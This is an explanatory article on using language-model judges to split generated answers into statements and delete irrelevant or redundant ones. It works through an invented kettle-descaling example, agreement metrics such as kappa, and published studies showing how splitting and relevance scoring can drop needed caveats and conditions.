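# Using a language model to remove irrelevant and redundant statements from generated text: how reliable it is and how needed content gets lost

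## How an answer is filtered statement by statement

Language models tend to write longer answers than a question needs, and statement-level filtering shortens an answer after a model has written it. A program splits the answer into statements, each a single self-contained piece of information. A language model, called the judge, then labels or scores each statement for irrelevance and redundancy, and the program deletes those that fail. The judge may or may not be the model that wrote the answer. A statement is irrelevant if it does not help answer the question, either directly or as necessary context, and redundant if it adds nothing to the rest of the answer. The term "filter" refers to the whole procedure, from the first split to the shortened text that reaches the reader.

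Surplus text is easy to see in answers to simple questions. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, wrote the shortest sufficient reply to each, and counted the extra characters that 76 models produced. Asked which planet is the largest in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added correct but unrequested details, including diameters, comparisons with the Earth and, in one case, the Great Red Spot. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, produced the least surplus text of all 76, so greater capability had not made answers shorter. Because the prompts were chosen to need only short replies, the results are weak evidence of how much surplus text there is in answers that need three paragraphs.

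Extra text costs money because commercial providers charge by the token, a chunk of text often smaller than a word. Generating it also uses energy. *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) measured about 1.9 joules per generated token for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Extra text also takes up readers' attention, which is harder to measure. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that longer AI replies in tutoring conversations were associated with lower understanding and more renewed confusion among students. The study did not experimentally vary the length of replies, so students with harder problems may simply have received longer explanations.

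A filter can reduce reading time and the computation needed for any later step that takes the answer as input, such as a second model that summarises it. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) points out that deleting text does not save the computation already used to generate it.

Asking for a short answer takes less computation than filtering a long one. Alyosify and colleagues found that an instruction to be concise shortened the answers of three open models by 36–50%, but the models wrote different, smaller answers instead of leaving out repetitions. A filter starts from the full answer and removes identifiable pieces of it, so a person can check each deletion. Its goal is close to the definition in *ConCISE* (2025), which counts an answer as concise if no word can be removed without harming its meaning or accuracy.

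### The steps, run on one answer

Suppose someone asks how to get limescale out of a kettle, and a model replies with this invented answer:

> Kettles come in steel, glass and plastic. To remove limescale, half-fill the kettle with equal parts of white vinegar and water. Bring it to the boil and leave it for an hour. Check first that the kettle holds no bleach-based cleaner, because bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. Then empty the kettle and rinse it twice. Tea tastes best with freshly drawn water. In short, vinegar and water will clear the limescale.

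The program first splits the answer into statements. Here it produces seven, one per sentence, though a long sentence will often yield several. The program also rewrites statements that depend on the ones around them. For example, it changes "bring it to the boil" to name the vinegar and water, since the judge may receive the statement alone.

Next, the judge scores each statement for relevance to the question, here from 0 to 1. A separate check compares the statements with one another to find repetition. The program then deletes any statement that scores below a threshold, 0.5 in this example, or that the second check marked as a repetition. The scores below, like the answer, are invented.

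| | Statement | Relevance score | Repeats another? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettles come in steel, glass and plastic. | 0.55 | no | keep |
| 2 | To remove limescale, half-fill the kettle with equal parts of white vinegar and water. | 0.95 | no | keep |
| 3 | Boil the vinegar and water and leave it for an hour. | 0.95 | no | keep |
| 4 | Check first that the kettle holds no bleach-based cleaner, because bleach and vinegar give off chlorine gas. | 0.35 | no | delete |
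| 5 | Empty the kettle and rinse it twice. | 0.90 | no | keep |
| 6 | Tea tastes best with freshly drawn water. | 0.10 | no | delete |
| 7 | Vinegar and water will clear the limescale. | 0.90 | yes, statement 2 | delete |

Finally, the program rejoins the remaining statements in their original order. The reader learns that kettles come in three materials and is then told to mix, boil, wait, empty and rinse. Four of the seven statements remain, a claim retention of 57%. The result reads smoothly, and a reader cannot tell from it that the program removed a warning about poisonous gas from the middle.

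The low score for statement 4 is understandable, because the question mentions neither bleach nor gas and most kettles contain no bleach. Statement 1 shares the word "kettle" with the question and scores higher. Changing the threshold does not fix this, because any value low enough to keep the warning also keeps the remark about steel and glass.

Real filters have more parts than this sketch. The one in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) splits sentences into statements, rewrites the statements twice so that each makes sense alone, scores them for relevance and then removes repetitions. For an answer with $S$ sentences and $F$ statements, it needs $S + 3F + S'$ model calls, where $S'$ is the number of sentences that still hold more than one statement at the last step. The kettle answer would take 28 calls. In a test on expert-written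 medical conclusions, with the relevance step switched off, using a smaller model for the later steps cut the price from 35 to 13 cents per conclusion. At that price the filter can easily cost more than the tokens it removes, so the reason to use it has to be that it saves the reader time or that a later step benefits from cleaner input.

### A number, or a changed answer

The same scores serve two purposes. One is evaluation, where developers use them to grade a system. DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy*, a measure in a software library for testing language-model applications, has a model extract the statements of an answer and label each as relevant or not. The score is the number of relevant statements divided by the total, and by default an answer passes at 0.5. This scoring doesn't change the answer that the reader sees. Jung and colleagues also filter for evaluation. They compare AI-written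 medical conclusions with expert ones and use their filter to select which statements to compare.

In deletion, the labels decide what the reader sees.

When the kettle answer is evaluated, the judge accepts statements 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, which gives a score of 5/7, or 0.71. A careful person would reject statement 1 and accept statement 4, and would also arrive at 5/7. The judge's two wrong labels cancel out, so the score is correct. If the same labels are used to delete statements, however, the answer keeps its useless opening and loses its warning. According to DeepEval's documentation, preamble, caveats and tangents lower the score even when the core answer is correct. That is tolerable in a score, but a developer who uses such labels to delete text will lose the caveats along with the tangents.

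Errors do not always cancel, of course, but in evaluation there is a remedy when they do not. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work with judges that mark whole responses as correct or incorrect; the arithmetic is the same for relevant and irrelevant statements. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good items, $q_1$ the share of good items that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of bad items that it rejects. The judge will then on average accept a share

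$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a system that is right half the time gets a grade of 0.6. Anyone who knows the two rates can solve the equation for $\theta$ and recover 0.5, and a sample of human-labelled items is enough to estimate the rates. In one reported setting, about 200 labelled items narrow the uncertainty to an interval of 0.1. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when developers compare two models and apply one set of error rates to both, the corrected result can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence.

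No equivalent correction exists for deletion. The equation estimates how many labels in a collection are wrong, but not which ones, so it cannot be used to restore the bleach warning.

### False deletion and false retention

A statement is needed if removing it would make the answer incomplete, misleading or wrong. Removing a needed statement is a false deletion, and keeping an irrelevant or redundant one is a false retention. In the kettle example, the filter removed statement 4, a false deletion, and kept statement 1, a false retention.

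False retentions are easier for readers to notice than false deletions. Readers can skip a pointless sentence about steel and glass in a second or two, but if the warning has been deleted, they have no reason to look for it. A developer will therefore learn a good deal about false retentions from user complaints, but very little about false deletions.

How much worse it is to delete a needed statement than to keep an unneeded one depends on the setting, and health is an obvious bad case. Jung and colleagues call it "decision loss" when an omission changes what somebody does. They note that leaving out a harm, or the uncertainty of a finding, can do this while barely changing an accuracy score. They add that the damage may differ between users, as in the kettle example, where the warning is useless to nearly everyone but vital to the person who bleached the kettle that morning. A judge that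 scores relevance to the question without information about who asked it cannot distinguish these users.

The balance between false deletion and false retention is different in other settings. If the full answer is one click away, the reader can undo a false deletion by clicking. If the question has a one-word answer, as with the largest planet, the filter can remove everything except that word without harm. False retention matters more when the answer is read aloud, or when thousands of answers go into a later step that charges for every token. And if the tutoring result holds up in an experiment, surplus text may do more harm to a confused student than taking an extra second or two to read.

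False deletions are common enough to plan for. Alyosify and colleagues read 936 passages that their filter withheld and judged that 59% of the deletions lost content or damaged the answer's form. Their filter checked for redundancy, not irrelevance, so the figure does not apply directly to filters that remove irrelevant statements.

### Measuring a judge against people

Researchers test a judge by comparing its labels with people's labels for the same statements. For example, people and the judge might each mark 10 of 100 statements as irrelevant, with 5 statements marked by both.

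| | Judge: irrelevant (delete) | Judge: relevant (keep) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: irrelevant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| People: relevant | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judge and people give the same label to 90 statements (5 + 85), an agreement of 90%. That seems high enough to trust the judge to delete statements.

Precision, the share of the judge's deletions that people would also have made, is 50% (5 of 10). Recall, the share of the irrelevant statements that the judge deleted, is also 50% (5 of 10). People called the other five deleted statements relevant, but a relevant statement isn't always needed, so the table doesn't show how many of those five deletions removed needed content.

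Agreement looks so good because most statements are relevant and both sides mostly say so. A judge that marked nothing at all as irrelevant would agree with people on 90% of these statements too. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes the general point that a classifier can score high on accuracy just by always choosing the majority class. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

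$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90. Chance agreement $p_e$ is the probability that both label a statement irrelevant by chance plus the probability that both label it relevant by chance, or 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that never deletes anything.

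Gaps of this size are normal. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. An advertised agreement of 85% on that test corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The gap was much smaller on another of the paper's benchmarks, about 10 points on average, and labelling single statements is a different task from choosing between whole answers, so the gap must be calculated separately for each task.

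Kappa does not distinguish between the two kinds of error, which is a serious weakness for filtering. A judge that marks only 2 of the 100 statements, both correctly, has a kappa of 0.31 and deletes nothing that people wanted. A judge that marks 20, including all 10 that people marked, has a kappa of 0.62 but deletes ten relevant statements. Only precision shows that the first judge is plainly the better choice for a medical answer.

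The share of irrelevant statements matters as well. *Balanced Accuracy* criticizes kappa because it can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even if the judge handles that label well. That may be a fair complaint when choosing among judges, but when the judge is used to delete statements, the drop is a useful warning. If the judge from the table still catches half of the irrelevant statements and wrongly marks about one relevant statement in eighteen, but only 20 statements in 1,000 are irrelevant, it deletes 10 irrelevant statements and about 54 relevant ones. Kappa falls to roughly 0.21, and five out of six deletions are wrong.

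## Splitting an answer into statements

The kettle answer was easy to split because each of its seven sentences made one point. A sentence in a medical conclusion often reports several findings, each with its own conditions, and a program that separates the findings can drop the conditions. The judge never receives content lost at this stage, so changing the threshold later cannot restore it.

Jung and colleagues describe their pipeline in enough detail to follow step by step, and they include the prompts. They built it for SciConBench, a benchmark of 9,214 health questions. Each question is paired with the experts' conclusion from a Cochrane review, which is a systematic review of the studies on one clinical question. The pipeline splits both these conclusions and the ones AI systems write for the same questions into statements.

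### The six steps

The last column shows how many of the $S + 3F + S'$ model calls each step uses, where $S$ is the number of sentences, $F$ is the number of statements, and $S'$ is the number of sentences that still hold several statements at the end.

| Step | Done by | Takes in | Returns | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence splitting | ordinary software | the conclusion | sentences | 0 |
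| Decomposition | GPT-5.1 | one sentence, its paragraph, the question | statements | $S$ |
| Decontextualization | GPT-5.1 | one statement, the paragraph, the question | the statement with vague references replaced | $F$ |
| Rewriting incomplete facts | GPT-5 mini | one statement, the paragraph | the statement, completed if necessary | $F$ |
| Relevance filtering | GPT-5 mini | one statement, the paragraph, the question | "Foo" (keep) or "Not Foo" (delete) | $F$ |
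| Redundancy filtering | GPT-5 mini | one sentence and all its statements | the statements to keep | $S'$ |

NLTK, a standard language-processing library, splits the text into sentences, and additional rules fix its mistakes. These rules rejoin names broken at an initial and merge a bulleted list into one sentence so that the items keep their context. Other rules delete chatter such as "Happy to help" and any sentence shorter than ten characters or two words. Deleting short sentences does little harm in a medical conclusion, but in everyday answers it would remove "No." and "Jupiter.", which may be all the reader wanted.

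GPT-5.1 splits each sentence into statements. It receives five worked examples and instructions to infer nothing beyond the sentence, leave out remarks about the review itself, and turn the reviewers' judgements into direct claims. For example, if the reviewers downgraded the certainty of the evidence because of imprecision, GPT-5.1 should write that imprecision reduced the certainty of the evidence on that topic.

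Decontextualization means rewriting a statement, such as "bring it to the boil" in the kettle answer, so that it makes sense alone. The model replaces pronouns, shortened names and phrases like "this event" with what they refer to, and it must not add or change a claim.

A statement that names everything properly can still mislead if it leaves out part of the original claim. Jung and colleagues therefore added a rewriting step based on *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking the facts in long answers. GPT-5 mini checks each statement for unclear references, comparisons with one side missing, and missing conditions, then restores the missing part. The prompt gives the example of a claim that sustainable aviation fuels cut emissions by 80%, which lacks the words "compared to jet fuels".

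Relevance filtering comes after all this rewriting. The prompt defines "Foo" as directly relevant to the question or useful as background. Jung and colleagues borrowed the nonsense labels from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system, because a model asked whether something is "relevant" may apply a different meaning of the word from the one defined in the prompt. Statements that might be useful background count as "Foo", while generic replies and anything merely implied count as "Not Foo". The label is binary, with no score or threshold. Jung and colleagues skip this step for conclusions written by experts, reasoning that the experts were already answering the question.

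The last step removes repetition within a single sentence, and the prompt favours keeping a statement when in doubt. The pipeline creates much of this repetition, because statements from the same sentence overlap once each includes its full context. The step does not remove repetition across sentences. In the kettle answer, the closing line about vinegar and water would remain, because the instruction it repeats is in a different sentence.

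Jung and colleagues used the larger model for the early steps, where mistakes do the most damage, and turned off its reasoning mode because that produced better statements. The cost depends mainly on the number of statements. AI-written conclusions yielded between 16 and 54 statements on average, depending on the system, at 11 to 51 cents per conclusion. The most expensive ones, written by GPT-5.1 with search tools, had about 12 sentences and 53 statements, and each required more than 170 model calls. Without tools, GPT-5.1 wrote a conclusion for under 5 cents, and splitting and filtering it cost another 40.

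### What the doctors checked

Two medical doctors compared 200 sentences with the 469 statements drawn from them. Half the sentences came from AI-written conclusions and half from expert-written ones. Both doctors labelled the same 20 sentences (46 statements) so that Jung and colleagues could measure agreement, and then each labelled another 90 alone. The last column gives Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works better when one label is rare.

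| What the doctors judged | Passed | Raw agreement | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: the statement matches the meaning of the sentence | 96.4% of statements | 95.7% | 0.955 |
| Completeness: it is one piece of information with all essential context | 96.0% of statements | 84.8% | 0.836 |
| Comprehensiveness: the statements together capture the sentence | 98.0% of sentences | 70.0% | 0.597 |
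| No redundancy: no statement repeats another | 90.5% of sentences | 75.0% | 0.680 |

The faithfulness results are good. The 98% for comprehensiveness, the figure most relevant to lost content, is less reliable than it looks. The doctors disagreed about 6 of the 20 sentences they both read, and their guidelines were to look for essential details and not worry about minor or contextual ones. The step designed to remove repetition also missed some, in 13% of the AI-written sentences and 6% of the expert-written ones.

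The check covers the statements that the pipeline produced, but it does not measure false deletions by the relevance step. None of the four questions is about whether the answer needed a statement that the model had labelled "Not Foo", and the step was off for the expert-written half of the sample. To measure the false-deletion rate, doctors would have to review the rejected statements and mark the needed ones.

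Jung and colleagues also ran 100 expert conclusions through the whole evaluation as if a model had written them. They scored 0.95 out of 1, which Jung and colleagues take as a sign that the pipeline loses little. But the score is weak evidence about omissions, because it depends only on whether the review supports the extracted statements and whether the conclusion supports the statements extracted from it. If splitting drops a finding, neither check covers it, so the score doesn't fall.

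### What splitting loses

Jung and colleagues report two kinds of failure, both rare in their sample. One is overstated certainty. For example, a source sentence about melatonin for people with breast cancer mentions "some studies" that also noted reduced chemotherapy toxicity, but the extracted statement says melatonin is associated with reduced toxicity "in some treatment settings". This turns a remark about how many studies found an effect into a claim about where the effect occurs. The prompts may have encouraged the change, since they rule out statements that refer to specific studies and list "many studies" among the vague references to replace. But "some studies" may be the reader's only sign that the evidence is limited.

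The other failure is leaving out the effect size. One conclusion about children with juvenile arthritis who take TNF inhibitors, a class of immune-suppressing drugs, could not exclude a "modestly higher" risk of lymphoma. The conclusion gave a hazard ratio of 2.64 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 7.51), meaning that the estimated rate was 2.64 times that of the comparison group, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a sevenfold increase. The extracted statement keeps "modestly higher" and drops the numbers.

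A relevance judge would probably accept both statements, and rightly, since both are about the question. But a good relevance score doesn't repair the damage done earlier, when the answer was split.

Error rates for splitting vary widely between studies. Liu and colleagues ran SAFE's splitter on answers to 14 prompts from real users and had four people examine the resulting 451 statements, 12.7% of which they found incomplete. Of those, 51% had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference and 6% lacked one side of a comparison. For example, the splitter dropped the condition from a claim that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports far fewer errors for a different splitter. Of 410 statements from 15 answers, many of them biographical, one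 was unfaithful and 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding context. Biographies consist largely of facts that hold without conditions, which probably explains part of the difference.

Finding the incomplete statements is hard for a model too. In tests by Liu and colleagues, single models agreed with people about which statements were incomplete at an average kappa of only 0.33. They therefore rewrote any statement that at least one of three models flagged, which caught 89% of the incomplete ones. False alarms matter little here, because rewriting a complete statement usually does not damage it. Jung and colleagues use a single, newer model for this step.

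Medical advice often includes conditions, which can be lost when an answer is split into statements. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence advising that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, "they may recommend that you see a specialist". FActScore, a widely used fact-checking method, split it into three statements: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and they may recommend a specialist. The first two are assertions that the answer never made. They also don't obviously answer a patient's question, so a relevance filter could delete them and leave the referral to a specialist unconditional.

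Huang and colleagues labelled the statements from three such medical answers by hand. FActScore produced 75 statements, of which 17 were incomplete and 18 redundant. A prompt written for medical text produced 39, of which 4 were incomplete and 2 redundant. Three answers are very few, but it is plausible that the medical prompt produces fewer flawed statements.

Statements can be faithful to a text and still omit much of it. *ReqGenX* (Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026) used three models to split seven software specifications into statements. The statements were typically faithful, with median scores between 0.96 and 0.99 on an automatic measure, but they covered from 35.6% to 93.5% of the source. The lowest figures overstate how much was lost by accident, because a reworded passage could fall below the similarity cut-off for being counted as covered, and a reviewing model had deliberately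 removed vague or redundant statements.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, make the trade-off easier to see by running four splitters, all using GPT-4o, on the same 396 chatbot answers. "Supported" is the share of statements that follow from the source text, and "covered" is the share of checkable information that the statements include.

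| Splitter | Statements | Supported | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

Almost all of VeriScore's statements were supported by the text, but it missed 44% of the checkable content. DnD missed the least checkable content, but about one in nine of its statements did not follow from the text. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed themselves, did well on both measures.

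Using any of these tools in a relevance filter carries a risk. VeriScore and Claimify are designed for fact-checking and to skip whatever can't be verified, including recommendations. "Empty the kettle and rinse it twice" is neither true nor false, so such a splitter could discard the instructions and keep the remark about steel, glass and plastic. Huang and colleagues found that VeriScore extracted nothing from 15% of one set of medical answers and from 54% of another set that was shorter and less carefully written.

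*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) rejects this kind of filtering for veterinary answers because it risks losing claims that matter. It keeps every claim and scores how much harm each could do if it were wrong.

### How large a statement should be

There is no natural smallest statement. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban can be split into one claim per state, but the California claim could be reduced further to "California has implemented a ban" and finally to "California exists".

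Splitting an answer into small statements can remove the connections between them. The bleach warning in the kettle answer could become two statements, one telling the reader to check for bleach-based cleaner and one noting that bleach and vinegar give off chlorine gas. On its own, the first gives no reason to check and the second gives no instruction, and a judge might keep either without the other. Judges may also mark short texts down, which is a separate problem. Large statements can join content that should be judged separately. If the answer had put the remark about tea and the instruction to rinse into one sentence, a filter working on whole sentences would have to keep or remove both. Whatever size is chosen, statements that are complete in themselves can still depend on one another.

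Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, proposed a middle size for statements, the "molecular" fact, which contains just enough context to be unambiguous. Their example is a sentence about a medal won by Ann Jansson. Her name alone doesn't identify her, so the statement should call her a Swedish footballer. Her date of birth and club would also identify her, but then anyone checking the medal would have to confirm those details too.

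Gunjal and Durrett also measured how often added context overloads a statement, using 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. In a typical case, the rewritten version of "The album was released in 2018" names the album but also calls it a compilation. They generated evidence that supported the original claim but not the added detail, and counted how often the verdict changed from supported to unsupported. It changed for 13.4% of claims with a simple rewriting prompt and 3.9% with SAFE's stricter prompt. A manual check confirmed that 72.5% and 43.8% of these cases were overloaded, or roughly 10% and 2% of all claims.

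Leaving too little context in a statement can also change its fact-checking verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson fact-checked each statement and a version of it with as much context as possible. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of statements, depending on the splitter and the search engine. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" came from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker who found that he opposes regulation of AI might mark the statement false.

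Fact-checking studies disagree on whether splitting helps the judge. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that it left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged and had mixed results for smaller checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into yes/no sub-questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model into side issues. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests that such results conflict because splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and reliable labels.

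The size of the statements and the way a splitter divides the text both affect how well the statements can be checked. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers did not perform best on statements of the size that FActScore's prompt produces. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a specially trained splitter produced about as many statements as VeriScore (8.14 against 8.33 on average), but later verdicts improved by 2 points on F1, which combines precision and recall.

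These five studies measure whether a judge gets the facts right, so their numbers do not transfer to relevance, but the underlying problem probably does. A fragment may not show a relevance judge what purpose it served in the answer, and a side detail split from its sentence is likely to be judged on its own. Added context may also bias relevance judgments in a way that is not a concern for fact-checking. The decontextualization step of Jung and colleagues uses the question as context, so a marginal statement can pick up words from the question and look more relevant than it did in the answer.

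### Keeping the original wording

A developer can avoid some of these losses by keeping the original text next to the rewritten statement. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) does this when summarising several documents. The model returns each statement with an exact quotation from the source, and ordinary software locates the quotation there. If decontextualization inserts the wrong name or date, the quotation is still intact. A filter could use the same method by having the judge score the rewritten statement but showing the reader the original words, including "some studies" and the hazard ratio.

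*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells the model to copy claims exactly as written, even implausible ones, so that it doesn't correct them. The method also takes at most ten claims from each answer. That limit may be acceptable for spotting errors, but a filter that rebuilt the answer from those claims would lose any claims after the tenth.

Keeping the original wording brings back the problem of size, because a sentence may contain one statement that the judge accepts and another that it rejects. Removing only the rejected part means rewriting the text again, with the same risks as before. The cautious rule is to print the whole sentence if the judge accepts any of its statements. This leaves in some irrelevant text, but it also keeps a condition with the advice it limits when both are in the same sentence.

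## Scoring each statement for relevance

After splitting the text into statements, the program gives each one a relevance label or score. Most filters do this by prompting a language model to judge the statement, though some calculate a score from text similarity instead. Either way, the result depends on how relevance is defined, and a warning or a piece of background can count as relevant under one definition but not another.

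### What the judge receives and returns

The judge receives at least the question and the statement. DeepEval's judge uses only the question and the answer, not any documents the system retrieved, so a false statement passes if it addresses the question. Jung and colleagues also give the judge the paragraph the statement came from.

*GameCommBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated game commentary, gives its judge a background claim together with the clauses that describe and analyse the current clip. The claim is relevant if it meaningfully supports, explains or contextualizes at least one of those clauses, and the judge must list the ones it matched. Commentary doesn't answer a question, but the rule could still help a relevance filter. The bleach warning in the kettle answer would probably pass, because it supports the instruction to use vinegar. However, the rule would also keep background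 that supports a tangent. For example, an explanation of why fresh water makes better tea would pass because it supports the remark about tea.

The simplest output is yes or no, like the "Foo" labels of Jung and colleagues. Some tools add a middle verdict. In HexDocs' *Answer Relevancy Metric*, the judge can return "idk" for ambiguous statements, such as supporting information. Mastra, a toolkit for building AI applications, has an "unsure" verdict that counts as 0.3 of a relevant statement by default. An answer with six statements marked "yes", two "unsure" and two "no" scores (6 + 0.6)/10, or 0.66. Partial credit works for an average, but a filter has to either keep or delete each statement. Its developer must decide which to do for the middle verdict, and under HexDocs' definition that decision affects much of the context in an answer.

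Other judges return a number. *ChunkRAG* (2024), a filter for retrieved passages, prompts a model to score relevance between 0 and 1, then to reflect on the score and adjust it if necessary. DeepEval has an optional mode in which a separate model, Jev, estimates the probability that a statement is relevant. Statements above 0.65 count as relevant, those below 0.35 as irrelevant, and the rest as borderline. With numeric scores, a developer can change the threshold without running the judge again. But ChunkRAG's prompt defines only the two ends of its scale, so the meaning of a score such as 0.6 depends on how the model interprets the scale.

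### The answer-relevancy formula

Judgment Labs, which also makes evaluation software, grades whole answers with the same formula as DeepEval:

$$\text{answer relevancy} = \frac{\text{number of relevant statements}}{\text{total number of statements}}$$

This threshold applies to the whole answer, whereas the one in the kettle example applies to each statement. Judgment Labs uses 0.8 in its sample code, and DeepEval's default is 0.5. The number of irrelevant statements either threshold allows depends on how many statements the answer contains.

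| Irrelevant statements | Score of a two-statement answer | Score of a ten-statement answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | – | 0.7 |
| 5 | – | 0.5 |
| 6 | – | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the short answer can't contain any irrelevant statements, but the long one can contain two. At 0.5, the short answer can contain one and the long one five. A reader would be unlikely to find an answer with five irrelevant statements as focused as an answer with one.

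The score also depends on how the program splits the text. An answer with one useful sentence and one tangent scores 0.5 if each counts as one statement. If a different splitter breaks the useful sentence into four statements, the same answer scores 4/5 and passes at 0.8.

Repeating a relevant statement also raises the score, because the repeat counts as relevant too. Removing the redundant last line from the kettle answer would improve the answer but lower its score from 0.71 to 4/6, or 0.67. The formula also can't show whether a filter works, at least when the same judge does both the filtering and the scoring. Once the program has deleted every statement the judge rejected, the remaining statements score 1.0, even if the bleach warning is missing.

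### Generating questions from the answer

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, score relevance without labelling any statements. Their method, usually written RAGAS, works backwards from the answer. A language model reads the answer and generates questions that it could be answering. A second model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The program then compares the generated questions with the original one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The score is the average over the $n$ generated questions $q_i$:

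$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(q, q_i)$$

The current Ragas documentation sets $n$ to three by default. In its example, a user asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer says only that France is in western Europe. All the generated questions are about location, so they match only half of the original and the score drops. The answer-relevancy formula would give the same answer a perfect 1.0, since its only statement is relevant. RAGAS can therefore detect some missing content, which the ratio of statements cannot.

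Its scores are harder to interpret. In another example from the documentation, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place, and the answer gives only the date. This answer scores 0.917, even though there is nothing to add or remove.

Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, people chose the more relevant of two answers, and RAGAS made the same choice 78% of the time. When ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10 instead, it matched people's choices 52% of the time. But Es and colleagues had produced the weaker answers by telling ChatGPT to answer incompletely. The 78% is therefore evidence that RAGAS detects missing content, but the test didn't show whether it detects surplus content, which is what a filter has to find.

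RAGAS also gives one number for the whole answer, which doesn't show which statement to delete. A second measure by Es and colleagues is closer to filtering. A model extracts the sentences of a retrieved passage that could help answer the question, and the score is the share of the passage's sentences that it extracts. This measure matched people's choices in 70% of comparisons, the lowest agreement of the three measures they tested, and ChatGPT had particular trouble with long passages. They used a version of GPT-3.5, so current models would probably do better.

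### Graded scales

Grading statements on a scale can separate essential ones from merely useful ones. *Atomic Information Flow* (Gao, Zhou et al., 2026) traces which facts from search results and other tools end up in a model's answer. It prompts a model to split the retrieved text into facts and grade each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the user's question. A fact graded 5 is essential and directly answers the question, a 4 directly supports or answers part of it, a 3 is somewhat related, a 2 is tangential and not useful for answering, and a 1 has no connection.

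The prompt includes worked examples for the model to imitate. In one of them, a user asks why their video streaming account is suspended.

| Fact from the retrieved text (shortened) | Grade |
|---|---|
| A payment failed, so the account is suspended. | 5 |
| Adding a valid card restores access immediately. | 5 |
| Suspension does not cancel the billing cycle. | 4 |
| The settings tab is the place to update payment details. | 4 |
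| The system retries pending charges every 48 hours. | 3 |
| Support staff cannot lift the suspension without payment. | 3 |
| It is a good idea to ask the bank about blocks. | 2 |

The advice about the bank gets the lowest grade. That is reasonable for most users, but if a bank block caused the payment to fail, this advice is the most useful line in the list. The caveat about the billing cycle gets a 4, although it doesn't explain the suspension. In another example, about recovering a deleted file, the caveat that permanently deleted files need specialized software also gets a 4. So caveats can get grades from 2 to 4, even in examples chosen to teach the scale.

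A judge could give the bleach warning a 2 or a 3 because it doesn't answer any part of the question about limescale, or a 4 for directly supporting the vinegar method. A filter that deletes everything below 4 would remove the warning if it got a 2 or a 3.

Gao and colleagues also print a full set of grades that a model assigned. The question was which American country singer, with a career of almost 60 years, recorded the album *Here I Am Again*, and the answer is Loretta Lynn. The model gave a 5 to the fact that this was her last studio album with Decca Records and a 3 to its release date and label, though neither is needed to answer the question. It also gave a 5 to the fact that Brenda Lee, a different singer, is an American performer.

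Nobody checked these grades systematically. Gao and colleagues reviewed 50 cases by hand, but only to check the splitting and the matching of facts to answers. They also tested whether the grades helped predict which answers were correct on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps. The share of an answer that came from retrieved facts was the best predictor when they counted facts of every grade, and became weaker as they raised the minimum grade. The test graded retrieved facts rather than statements from a finished answer, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a high grade marks a needed statement.

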